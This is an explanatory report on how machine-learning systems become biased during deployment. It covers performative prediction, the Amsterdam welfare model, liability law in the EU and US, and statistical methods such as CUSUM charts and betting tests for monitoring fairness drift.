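Srinivasan also found, surprisingly, that being fair in every round did not make the bank fair over the whole period. For example, suppose a lender approves 80% of the good borrowers in both groups one year and 40% the next. Group A has 100 good borrowers in the first year and 50 in the second, while group B has 50 and then 100. Over the two years, the lender approves 100 of group A's 150 good borrowers (67%) but only 80 of group B's 150 (53%). A developer who promises equal treatment therefore has to state the period the promise covers.

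Other work also shows how much the result depends on people's reactions. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* describes a study in which favourable decisions could either give people a "leg-up" or reduce their motivation. The same fairness rule helped when the leg-up effect was stronger, but could otherwise reinforce the disparity.

*Simulating Eutopia* (2026), a newer lending simulation, found that rules based on equal opportunity left a fifth to a quarter of each group without any loans. The disadvantaged group's access to credit also declined over time. These results do not strictly contradict the Google study, which compared total lending under two kinds of bank, but a lender could form quite different expectations depending on which study it read. *Simulating Eutopia* describes long-term outcomes as hard to anticipate "even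 in the simplest setups".

### When repeated retraining settles down

A developer who knew which model repeated retraining would eventually produce could check that model for bias before launch. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when such a final model exists. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome, as when a lender charges a higher interest rate because it predicts a default, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

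Let θ stand for the model's weights and *D*(θ) for the data that arise once that model is in use. Each retraining chooses new weights that minimise the average error on the data produced under the old ones:

θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average error on *D*(θ(current)).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helps to produce returns the same weights. This happens when the model already fits that data.

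Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same mathematics can describe two groups of borrowers. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that 60% of one group and 40% of the other default before launch. The model learns to predict these rates, which are 10 points above and below 50%. The lender then charges the first group more and the second less, which moves each group's default rate further from 50% by a fifth of that 10-point difference.

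At the next retraining, the model finds a difference of 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12 points from 50%. Further rounds give 12.4 and 12.48, and the process settles at 12.5. The general formula is

stable difference = μ / (1 − ε),

where μ is the original difference and ε is the strength of the reaction. The gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 25. If ε were 0.35 instead of 0.2, it would grow to about 31. A lender that knew ε could calculate the final gap before making a single loan.

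The stable model's predictions are correct, but five points of the gap exist only because the lender acted on them. An accuracy test would not reveal this. In this example, choosing the model with the lowest possible error would widen the real gap to about 27 points, because more extreme default rates are easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a single stable point if three conditions hold:

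- The error is strongly convex in the weights. Roughly, its graph is a bowl that curves upwards everywhere at no less than a rate γ, so it has one lowest point.
- The error is smooth, meaning that its slope changes no faster than a rate β when the weights or the data change.
- The data do not react too strongly. Changing the weights by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, and ε is smaller than γ/β.

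Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a navigation app that sends drivers leaving a concert down a quick back road, which then jams. If the app learned from the jam and sent everybody back to the main road, its advice could alternate between the two roads indefinitely.

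The theorem is about accuracy and does not guarantee anything about groups. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when the developer releases it. This assumption does not fit the policing example, where records from earlier patrols affect later patrols. Large neural networks generally do not meet the theorem's strong convexity condition.

Developers usually do not know how people will react to a model, which is the biggest obstacle to using the theory as a forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer who does know this in enough detail can simulate any number of rounds without real-world testing. A lender, for instance, might use a small trial to estimate how interest rates affect defaults, but it would find it much harder to estimate how applicants will change their behaviour once they learn what the model rewards.

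### Combining predictors that are fair on their own

Another approach is to build a learning system only from predictors that have each passed a fairness test. Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018), in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, asked whether the combination would stay fair. Their learner has a fixed set of predictors and chooses how much weight to give each one in each case. It then receives the true outcome and adjusts the weights. The aim is to do about as well in the long run as the best single predictor.

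How much bias can be predicted before launch depends on the standard of fairness. Equalized odds requires equal rates across groups both of missing people who should be selected and of selecting people who should not be. Equalized error rates requires only that the total share of mistakes be the same for each group.

Suppose a hospital wants to give extra care to patients who would otherwise return within a month. Its patients fall into two groups of equal size, A and B, and it is equally busy in winter and summer. Over the year, half of each group needs extra care, but the share is 80% in winter and 20% in summer for group A, and 40% in winter and 60% in summer for group B. The hospital has two predictors, one that flags every patient and one that flags none, and each treats both groups identically.

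Across both groups, 60% of patients need care in winter and 40% in summer. A learner that adapts quickly will therefore flag everybody in winter and nobody in summer. The hospital could instead run a separate learner for each group using multiplicative weights, a standard method that weights each predictor by its whole past record. In winter, "flag everybody" builds a lead for group A and "flag nobody" builds one for group B, and both leads last through nearly all of summer.

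| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **One learner that changes with the season:** patients in need whom it flags | 80% | 40% |
| Total error rate | 20% | 60% |
| **A separate, slower learner for each group:** patients in need whom it flags | Nearly all | Almost none |
| Total error rate | About 50% | About 50% |

The separate learners have the same error rate for both groups, but nearly all their mistakes about group A lead to unnecessary care, while nearly all their mistakes about group B miss patients who need care. They therefore preserve equalized error rates but badly violate equalized odds. The error rates are equal partly because group A's rises from 20% to 50%.

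Blum and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee both equalized odds and performance close to that of the best predictor, even if it takes people's group into account. Running a separate multiplicative-weights learner for each group can guarantee equal error rates, provided each predictor has equal error rates on its own. A single shared learner of this kind cannot, and neither can methods that adapt better to changing conditions. The separate learners adapt more slowly, but they equalize error rates because they perform neither better nor worse than the best single predictor.

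These results concern what a learner can guarantee in every possible case, so they do not show how often real cases arrive in such an unfavorable order. They assume that the learner sees every outcome, so partial feedback is not the cause. Testing each component before launch cannot establish that the combined system will meet equalized odds. Which group is treated worse can depend on the order in which people arrive, which is rarely known in advance.

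### Predictions and live results

Amsterdam tested a welfare model for bias, corrected it, and then tried it on real applications. The model, Smart Check, picked out applications for further investigation, and an employee checked them. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, Smart Check learned from historical data, used 15 data points and underwent a bias analysis covering age, nationality and country of birth.

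Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that Amsterdam revised its model after early tests showed bias. The live pilot still showed some biases, including one against women, and the city abandoned the project. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post and so weaker evidence, says the model unfairly targeted migrants and men at first, and later Dutch nationals and women.

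If that account is right, Amsterdam foresaw that the model might be biased, and measured and corrected the bias, but was still wrong about which groups the live system would disadvantage. Amsterdam was unusually careful. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

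Smart Check was frozen, so it did not learn its new bias from the pilot. More likely, the live applicants differed from the people in the test data, the correction overshot, or chance played a part in a limited trial. The case shows that a forecast can fail even without feedback loops, though it is not evidence about the loops themselves. A system that learns in use has all the same problems, and its rules may also change after the test.

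Davis and colleagues (2025) trained clinical risk models on 2013 records from US veterans' hospitals to predict deaths and complications after surgery, then measured their performance on later patients for about ten years. Gaps in performance between groups defined by race and sex changed over time, which is called fairness drift. Updating the models to maintain their overall accuracy, including by retraining them, sometimes narrowed the gaps, sometimes widened them and sometimes made no difference. A hospital could have predicted that its model would need updating, but not whether an update would make it fairer.

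This study used past records, so the models did not influence the patients' treatment, as they might in live use. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) gives the example of a doctor who treats a patient to prevent a complication. If the treatment works, the next model learns from a patient who was at high risk but had no complication. Groups whose doctors respond to warnings more often could then look healthier than they are.

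The simulations described above offer little evidence of how accurately the size of a gap can be forecast. *FairSense* describes its simulations as a kind of "what-if" analysis. Its assumptions come from existing studies, and it compares its results with earlier analyses of the same kinds of system, not with a live system's record. For software that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, it reports no known earlier work on long-term fairness to compare with. *Simulating Eutopia* likewise offers a test-bed, not a forecast for any particular lender. The evidence lacks a study that predicts a gap before launch and then measures it in the same system.

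The closest thing to such a comparison is Meta's test of its advertising correction, though that test was about removing a bias, not how bias grows. The correction reduced skew in live use, but by less than Meta had predicted from simulations, even though Meta had built the system and had its own auction data.

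## Is bias learned in use a design flaw, and who is answerable for it?

Developers can often foresee how a learning system might become biased, but seldom against whom or by how much. Whether the resulting bias is a design flaw depends on how much of this they needed to foresee, and on whether "flaw" means a mistake by the designer or a fault in the system, no matter whose mistake it was.

### The Commission's argument

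Written out in full, the European Commission's argument has three premises, the last of them unstated:

1. Some systems become biased in use because of correlations they find in data.
2. Nobody could have prevented or anticipated this outcome at the design phase.
3. If nobody could have prevented or anticipated an outcome at the design phase, it does not come from a flaw in the design.

The conclusion is that this bias does not come from a design flaw.

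If the second premise is read narrowly, as a condition, it only specifies which cases the argument covers. The conclusion is then nearly true by definition, provided "flaw" means a designer's mistake. The real disagreement is about how many cases meet the condition.

A developer can prevent any bias learned in use by releasing a system that no longer learns, so if the condition is that nobody could have prevented the bias, it is never literally met. The Commission presumably meant outcomes that nobody could have prevented at a reasonable cost while still letting the system learn. Whether this excuses a developer then depends on how good the reason for learning is. A spam filter that never learned would soon be useless, but a lender that retrains its model every month for a tiny gain in accuracy could retrain less often.

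The count also depends on how precisely one describes the outcome. In the simulated city with two equal districts, one could foresee that patrols would concentrate in one district, but not which one.

Courts have faced this problem in negligence cases. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell in, and a boy was burned in an explosion that nobody would have expected. The House of Lords still held the Post Office responsible, because burns of some kind were foreseeable. By the same reasoning, not knowing which district the patrols would end up in would be a poor excuse for a police force.

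On the broad reading, the second premise must be true of every bias a system learns in use. On that reading the premise is false, because simulations can reveal some of these biases before launch. The argument therefore fails on the broad reading, whatever "flaw" means.

The third premise is also open to doubt. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the United States collapsed in a moderate wind in 1940 because of forces its designers did not understand. Most people would still call that a flaw in the bridge's design, even if they excused the designers. If "flaw" has this wider sense, an unforeseeable bias can be a design flaw too.

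The Commission may have meant the disputed sentence only to describe where a risk comes from, leaving open who should answer for it. When it turned to safety a few paragraphs later, it sorted the causes of accidents in much the same way, into flaws in design, problems with data, and other problems stemming from machine learning. It was concerned there that existing law might not deal with all of them.

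### Is it a design choice to let a system learn?

The main reply to the Commission's argument comes from the Future of Life Institute, although the Institute was discussing product liability and did not mention the disputed sentence. It argued that people already know self-learning systems can develop in unforeseen ways without close monitoring, so such developments are "entirely predictable" in general, even when their details are not. If that is right, a developer who lets a system learn without close monitoring has chosen a design with a known risk and can fairly be judged on that choice.

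This argument may seem too broad. Every car maker knows that a new model will have some fault it has not thought of. If that vague expectation were enough to make a fault a design flaw, everything that ever went wrong with a car would be a design flaw, and no learning system could be free of them either.

There are two differences. First, the Institute's claim is about systems that nobody monitors closely, so it is not an objection to learning itself. Second, developers of learning systems usually have a fairly specific idea of what may go wrong. A lender that retrains on its own loans knows that it has no repayment records for the people it refused, and the operator of a website that ranks tutors by clicks knows that some users are prejudiced. Each can look for the kind of bias that its data is likely to produce.

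It would be reasonable to require developers to take precautions against the kinds of harm they foresee. A particular bias would then count as a design mistake if suitable precautions would probably have prevented it or caught it early. Tay's design was mistaken by this standard, because people checking its replies could have stopped much of the abuse. But suppose a lender compares approvals by ethnic group every month, and a new version of its model develops a gap just after a check. By the time the next check catches the gap, the lender has wrongly refused 30 people. Those people have been harmed, even though it is hard to find a mistake in the design.

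### Who should pay when nobody was careless?

In its *Report for the European Commission's Whitepaper on AI 2020* (2020), the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group, suggested looking for a way to protect organisations in the lender's position. An organisation that could show it had taken all necessary measures would not be liable for damage from unintended behaviour that arose as its system encountered real-world data. The Institute added that such a framework would have to be extremely robust, so that organisations could not use it as an easy way to shed responsibility.

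The legal scholar Hildebrandt, in *Comments on White Paper on AI (EC)*, proposed nearly the opposite, strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) for those who profit from deploying a system. She reasoned that people who take risks with others' interests will think twice if they have to pay for the results. She also argued that automation makes harmful effects harder to foresee and correct, and that the proper response to uncertainty is to spend time and money investigating it before launch.

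Suppose a bank earns €300,000 a year more from a credit model that keeps learning than from a frozen one. Even with every sensible precaution, the learning model has a 2% chance each year of developing a bias that costs applicants €5 million in total. The expected cost is 2% of €5 million, or €100,000 a year. With the Montreal protection, the applicants bear that cost. With strict liability, the bank bears it and still earns an average of €200,000 a year more than it would with the frozen model, so it would keep the learning model.

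Suppose that learning is worth only €60,000 a year to the bank. A protected bank would still let the model learn, although applicants stand to lose more than the bank gains. A bank under strict liability would freeze the model. Strict liability would therefore stop only systems whose expected harm exceeds their benefit, which seems the right result.

The example assumes that the applicants sue, but most people refused a loan never find out that the model treated their group worse, and a bank that expects few claims has little reason to take care. A protection that organisations earn by keeping good records and taking precautions might then do more to prevent bias, though it would still leave the people harmed without compensation.

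### Emergent bias

The idea that bias can appear after a system is finished is much older than the White Paper. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or the designers' attitudes, technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, and emergent bias appears only in use, usually some time after the design is complete. One of their examples was a US programme for matching new doctors to hospitals, which put married couples at a disadvantage. This mattered more once many couples were graduating from medical school together.

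In that example, society changed while the program's rules stayed the same. Emergent bias is therefore a wider category than bias learned in use, and many cases of it involve frozen systems. Friedman and Nissenbaum still gave designers some responsibility for it. They advised designers to anticipate the likely contexts of use and to state a system's limits when they could not design it for every context. The term "emergent" describes only when a bias appeared, so it is not enough to determine whether somebody should have foreseen it.

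### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the best-known argument that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. Normally, the operator is responsible if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Holding either of them responsible is just only if they could control what the machine did. But a machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.

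Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias adds that a system which learns by trial and error must make errors, so they are a feature of the system and "not merely a product flaw". He wrote this 16 years before the Commission's similar sentence. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

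Matthias conceded in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers, but added that there may have been no safer system to sell. His concession moves responsibility back to an earlier choice, much as the Future of Life Institute later did. The lack of a safer system is plausible for a tower with 16 lifts and constantly changing traffic, but less so for a lender, which can retrain at intervals and inspect each version before using it.

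He also thought statistical knowledge irrelevant to responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular lift will not fail. That is a fair point about the executive's missed meeting, but it is much weaker when applied to discrimination, because a bias between groups is itself a statistical pattern. Although nobody can predict who will be stuck on which day, a building manager can easily measure whether people on one floor regularly wait longer than people on another.

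Later philosophers have disagreed about whether the gap exists and whether it matters. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* and a handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), deny that autonomous technology creates one. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, questioned why a gap would be a problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replied that a responsibility gap that isn't a problem makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further than Königs and argues that people should sometimes welcome such gaps. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) attributes some of the confusion to a defective concept of responsibility gaps and proposes splitting it in two, one part about knowledge and the other about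 control.

Much of this dispute becomes less pressing once we separate blame from other kinds of responsibility. A bank may deserve no blame for a bias in its credit model and still owe applicants an explanation, a correction and compensation. Matthias mostly treated moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Legal liability often does not require control. For instance, employers commonly have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong.

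Too many people may also be responsible. The developer chose what the credit model learns from, the bank chose to use it, and a manager may have ignored complaints. Each can blame the others, and an applicant has trouble finding out who did what. Matthias later put more weight on who holds power than on whether a system's behavior can be predicted. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

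### Product liability for systems that keep learning

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. The EU has had such rules since 1985. They include two defences that matter for learning systems. Under the later defect defence, a manufacturer is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Under the development risk defence, it is not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

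A developer could try to use both defences for anything a system learned after launch. The Future of Life Institute therefore asked the Commission to restrict them. It argued that a harmful pattern a system has learned is not a later defect, because buyers pay for the ability to learn, and that ability was there from the start. It added that a software update usually costs less than a traditional recall, and that some countries, such as Finland and Luxembourg, already had no development risk defence.

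The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) goes a long way in this direction. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, including software and online software services. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can rightly expect, and courts judging this must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after launch. In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the Parliament and Council add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes, which is almost exactly the Institute's argument.

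A manufacturer can no longer use the later defect defence if the defect comes from software within its control, and being able to send updates counts as control. The development risk defence survives in a narrower form. The test is the most advanced knowledge anybody could have obtained, not what the manufacturer knew, and it covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controlled the product. Member states may also keep existing national rules that exclude this defence, or introduce new ones for specific types of product.

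Suppose an app that checks photographs of moles finds 90% of skin cancers in both light-skinned and dark-skinned patients at launch. It keeps learning, mostly from light-skinned users, and two years later it finds 94% of cancers in light skin but only 78% in dark skin. It misses a tumour in a dark-skinned patient, who becomes seriously ill. The manufacturer still controlled the software, so it can't argue in its defence that the app was safe at launch. The development risk defence would probably fail too, since comparing results by skin tone would have revealed the problem.

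Other cases will be harder because the development risk defence depends on whether anybody could have discovered "the defectiveness", and a court could read that as either the specific pattern that the app learned or its ability to learn such patterns unchecked. The pattern may have been undiscoverable until it appeared, but the ability was obvious from the start. The recital supports the wider reading, though no court has yet had to apply the directive.

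Continuous learning can change a product so much that the law treats it as newly put into service, which restarts the ten-year period for claims. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, this happens only if the change increases or alters the risk and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it. Failing to foresee a change can therefore expose a manufacturer to claims for longer.

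In one respect, the directive is stricter than the Future of Life Institute wanted. The Institute would have let courts excuse a producer whose customer deliberately trained the system to cause harm. Under the directive, a third party's actions do not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was defective, so a coordinated attack like the one on Tay would be a weak excuse if somebody had been injured. The directive also has no general exemption for manufacturers who took all necessary measures.

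These rules do very little for most victims of biased systems. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of private data. Under another recital, discrimination alone should not trigger liability. The patient with the missed tumour can therefore claim, but somebody refused a loan or a job because of a biased model normally cannot. That person has to rely on discrimination law, data protection law or ordinary national rules on negligence. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

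### Indirect discrimination in the EU

The White Paper lists the main EU equality laws: the Race Equality Directive, a directive on equal treatment at work, and two on equal treatment of women and men. All four forbid indirect discrimination. This occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule or practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

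This definition requires neither intention nor foresight, so the Dutch and French bodies did not have to prove either against Meta. Lawmakers had good reason to leave both out, because a neutral rule can exclude people as effectively as an openly hostile one, and the victim can rarely prove what an employer was thinking. A learned correlation has no intention behind it, so a law that required intention would miss almost every case of bias learned in use.

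Suppose a lender's model approved 80% of majority applicants and 74% of minority applicants, and after retraining it approves 80% and 60%. The default rate on approved loans falls from 3.1% to 3.0%. Reducing defaults is a legitimate aim, but the lender would have to explain why it needs a model that refuses so many more minority applicants to lower the default rate by a tenth of a percentage point. A court would not need to decide whether the lender could have predicted the gap. When a system learns in use, its earlier versions are often evidence against its owner, because they show what the alternatives were.

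User preference is also a weak justification for putting people at a disadvantage. In *Bougnaoui* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer's objection to a worker's headscarf did not create a genuine requirement of the job. Although the case did not concern software, a similar argument would apply to a website that pushed minority tutors down the page because users avoided them.

The organisation that employs people or provides the service is normally answerable for the bias, even if it bought the system from someone else. It may be able to recover its costs from the developer under their contract. Showing that it was careful is unlikely to help it much. In *Dekker* (1990), which concerned a woman refused a job because she was pregnant, the Court of Justice held that where a country enforces equal treatment through civil liability, a breach is enough to establish liability without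 proof of fault.

The protection has gaps, though. EU law bans discrimination based on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation mainly at work, so a credit model biased against disabled borrowers may break national law without breaking an EU equality directive. The Commission also acknowledged that people may be unable to check how an AI system reached a decision about them. For most victims, getting evidence is probably a bigger obstacle than foreseeability.

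### Disparate impact in the United States

The US equivalent of indirect discrimination is called disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company whose diploma and test requirements excluded far more Black than white workers and had no proven connection to job performance. Congress wrote the principle into employment law in 1991. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does so, the worker can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

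Intent affects what a worker who wins can receive. Under the federal law on race and sex discrimination at work, courts can award damages for distress and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. In a disparate impact case, the worker can usually get back pay and an order to change the practice. An employer whose system learned a bias by accident is still liable, but typically for less.

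The federal government has largely stopped enforcing these rules. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to begin removing the principle from their regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates discrimination at work, decided to close its pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to drop the principle from its lending rules, and the housing department proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its disparate impact regulation.

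An executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress, so the 1991 employment provisions still stand. The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact also stands. Workers and tenants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. California's civil rights regulations, for example, have explicitly covered automated hiring systems since October 2025. The loss of federal enforcement matters more in programmes that receive federal money, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under the disparate impact rules for those programmes.

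Private lawsuits can also reach developers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the maker of screening software instead of the employers who had rejected him. A federal court in California allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed in 2024, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 it let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim. The court has not found that the software discriminated, but its rulings mean a developer cannot assume that only its customers will be answerable for what its system does.

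## How can a monitor tell that a running system has become biased?

A lender can be liable for a biased model even if nobody foresaw the bias, so it needs a way to detect bias when it develops. A monitor is a procedure that repeatedly measures a running system and raises an alarm when a measurement passes a limit. Whoever builds one has to choose what to measure, which groups to compare, what limit and time window to use, and who receives the alarm.

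### Designing the monitor

Suppose a lender decides 100 applications a day, a tenth of them from an ethnic minority, and retrains its model every week. It knows its approval rates the same evening, but it learns whether borrowers repay only months or years later, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The lender can therefore detect a gap in approval rates sooner, but error rates are better evidence of whether a gap is justified. It can track both if it decides beforehand which one it wants to equalise.

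An average can hide a decline in one group, as in the example of the chatbot update and the two dialects, but separate standards for each group have drawbacks too. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compared three standards for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. An average standard is the easiest to understand. Setting a minimum for each group prevents the average from hiding a group's decline, but the hospital needs more data to set the minimums and more tests to check them. The strictest standard forbids overconfident predictions for any group, however small. It can give the fastest warning, but the alarm may concern very few patients or a flaw that was present at launch.

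The limit consists of two numbers. One is the gap that the lender considers unacceptable, such as approval rates of 20% and 16%, which is the four-fifths ratio. The other is how strong the evidence must be before the alarm goes off. If the lender raised an alarm whenever the week's ratio fell below 0.8, a model that approves 20% of both groups would set it off by chance in roughly one week out of five, assuming 70 minority applicants a week.

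A short time window contains few people from small groups, but a long one mixes several versions of the model. If the newest of ten weekly versions has a gap of 4 points and the other nine have none, the gap measured over all ten weeks will be only 0.4 points.

Somebody also has to act on the alarm, and Feng and colleagues describe a quality assurance team that looks for the cause and chooses the remedy. An alarm does not prove bias, because the applicants may have changed rather than the model. The team therefore needs enough records to tell which one changed, and the authority to stop the model while it investigates.

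### How many decisions does it take?

Statisticians usually plan a test so that it wrongly flags a fair system 5% of the time (the 5% level) and detects a real gap of a given size 80% of the time (80% power). Let *p*(A) and *p*(B) be the selection rates of the larger and smaller groups, and let *r* be how many times larger group A is. The number of decisions needed on group B is then about

*n* = 7.85 · [*p*(B)(1 − *p*(B)) + *p*(A)(1 − *p*(A)) / *r*] / (*p*(A) − *p*(B))².

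The 7.85 comes from the 5% and the 80%. If the rates are 20% and 16% and the smaller group makes up a tenth of cases, *r* is 9 and the formula gives about 750 decisions on that group, or 7,500 in all. At 100 decisions a day, that takes 75 days, and weekly retraining changes the model about ten times in that period. The result then describes a mixture of models, most of which the lender no longer uses.

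A monitor can detect large gaps much sooner. If the rates were 20% and 12%, about 150 decisions on the smaller group would be enough, and the lender would have them in 15 days.

A lender that retrains at intervals can avoid some of the wait by running each new version on the last 7,500 applications before using it. This immediately gives 7,500 decisions from a single version. The lender can use them to check approval rates, but not to find out whether new borrowers will repay or how people will react to the new version.

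### The false-alarm problem

A monitor that tests a fair system every week at the 5% significance level will raise an average of 2.6 false alarms a year. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%. A team that investigates these alarms and finds nothing may soon stop taking them seriously.

The lender could instead test each week at about the 0.1% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%. But it would need about 2.2 times as many decisions to detect the same gap with the same power. Cumulative-sum charts and sequential tests handle the problem better because they combine evidence from different weeks.

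### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, used such charts to monitor a model that reads mammograms. The running total for an upward shift is

*S*(*i*) = max(0, *S*(*i* − 1) + *m*(*i*) − μ − *k*),

where *m*(*i*) is the latest measurement, μ is its normal average and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total can't fall below zero, so a good month does not build up credit that could hide a later problem. Kundu and colleagues set the alarm limit at four standard deviations of the measurement.

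Suppose a larger lender makes 4,000 decisions a week. The gap between its approval rates has averaged 2 points, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lender sets an allowance of 1 point and a limit of 8 points, so only the part of each week's gap above 3 points counts towards the total.

| Week | Gap in approval rates | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
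| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 8 |
| 7 | 6 | 11 (alarm) |

Together, these weeks are hard to explain by chance, though no single week would have stood out much. If the weekly gaps vary independently and follow a bell curve, this chart raises a false alarm about once every six and a half years on average. It detects a lasting increase of 2 points after about eight weeks.

Those figures assume that the lender knows the normal gap and its variation exactly. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested charts that had to estimate both. They simulated patients with 16 diseases in three populations, 48 runs in all, and widened the gap in error rates between insurance groups partway through each run. Each measurement covered a batch of 1,200 patients.

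| Alarm limit | Shifts detected (of 48) | Average delay if detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | About 1,800 patients | 59 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | 3,000 patients | 27 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 | About 3,400 patients | 11 |

Even the strictest limit gave a false alarm about every 52 batches, partly because the allowance was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The errors also depended heavily on the population. With the middle limit, one population had all 27 false alarms and another had seven of the eight missed shifts. A hospital that copies another hospital's limit could therefore get many more false alarms or missed shifts than it expects. The test used only three invented populations, so the exact figures will not apply to real ones.

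Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, used a chart to monitor 21 models that had been through a fairness correction, and simulated a partial return of each model's original bias. The chart added up any excess over a gap of 11 percentage points and raised an alarm once the total passed 10, so a smaller gap would never set it off, however long it lasted. It flagged nine models within two steps of launch, because the correction had never brought their gap below 10 points. It flagged five more seven or eight steps into the simulated shift, and never flagged the other seven. The gap in one of those seven reached about 13 points, but too late for enough excess to build up before the simulation ended.

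### A test that works by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that an auditor can check after every decision without increasing the risk of a false alarm. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit of money and repeatedly bets that the system favours one group. If the system is fair, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large profit is evidence that the system is unfair.

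The test for a gap in selection rates works as follows:

1. Choose α, the highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm, for example 5%. Set the wealth *K* to 1, and set both the bet λ and a running total *Q* to 0.
2. Take the next decision about someone in group A and the next about someone in group B. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. Let *g* be A's number minus B's.
3. Multiply *K* by 1 + λ · *g*.
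4. If *K* has reached 1/α, which is 20 here, raise the alarm and stop.
5. Otherwise, calculate *z* = *g* / (1 + λ · *g*) and add *z*² to *Q*. The new bet is λ + 2.22 · *z* / (1 + *Q*), but if this is above 0.5 or below −0.5, use 0.5 or −0.5 instead. Go back to step 2.

The first few rounds might go like this:

| Pair | Group A | Group B | Bet | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Refused | 0 | 1 |
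| 2 | Refused | Refused | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | Refused | Approved | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Approved | Refused | −0.24 | 0.38 |

The bets vary widely at first and stabilize as *Q* grows. An auditor who has to stop permanently without having raised an alarm may run one final test by drawing a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and raising the alarm if *K* is at least *U*/α.

If the system is fair, *g* is as likely to be 1 as −1, so each round leaves the bettor's expected wealth unchanged. Ville's inequality then guarantees that wealth starting at 1 has at most a one-in-20 chance of reaching 20, no matter how long the game lasts. The rule in step 5 affects how quickly the test detects bias but not this guarantee, as long as each bet depends only on earlier decisions.

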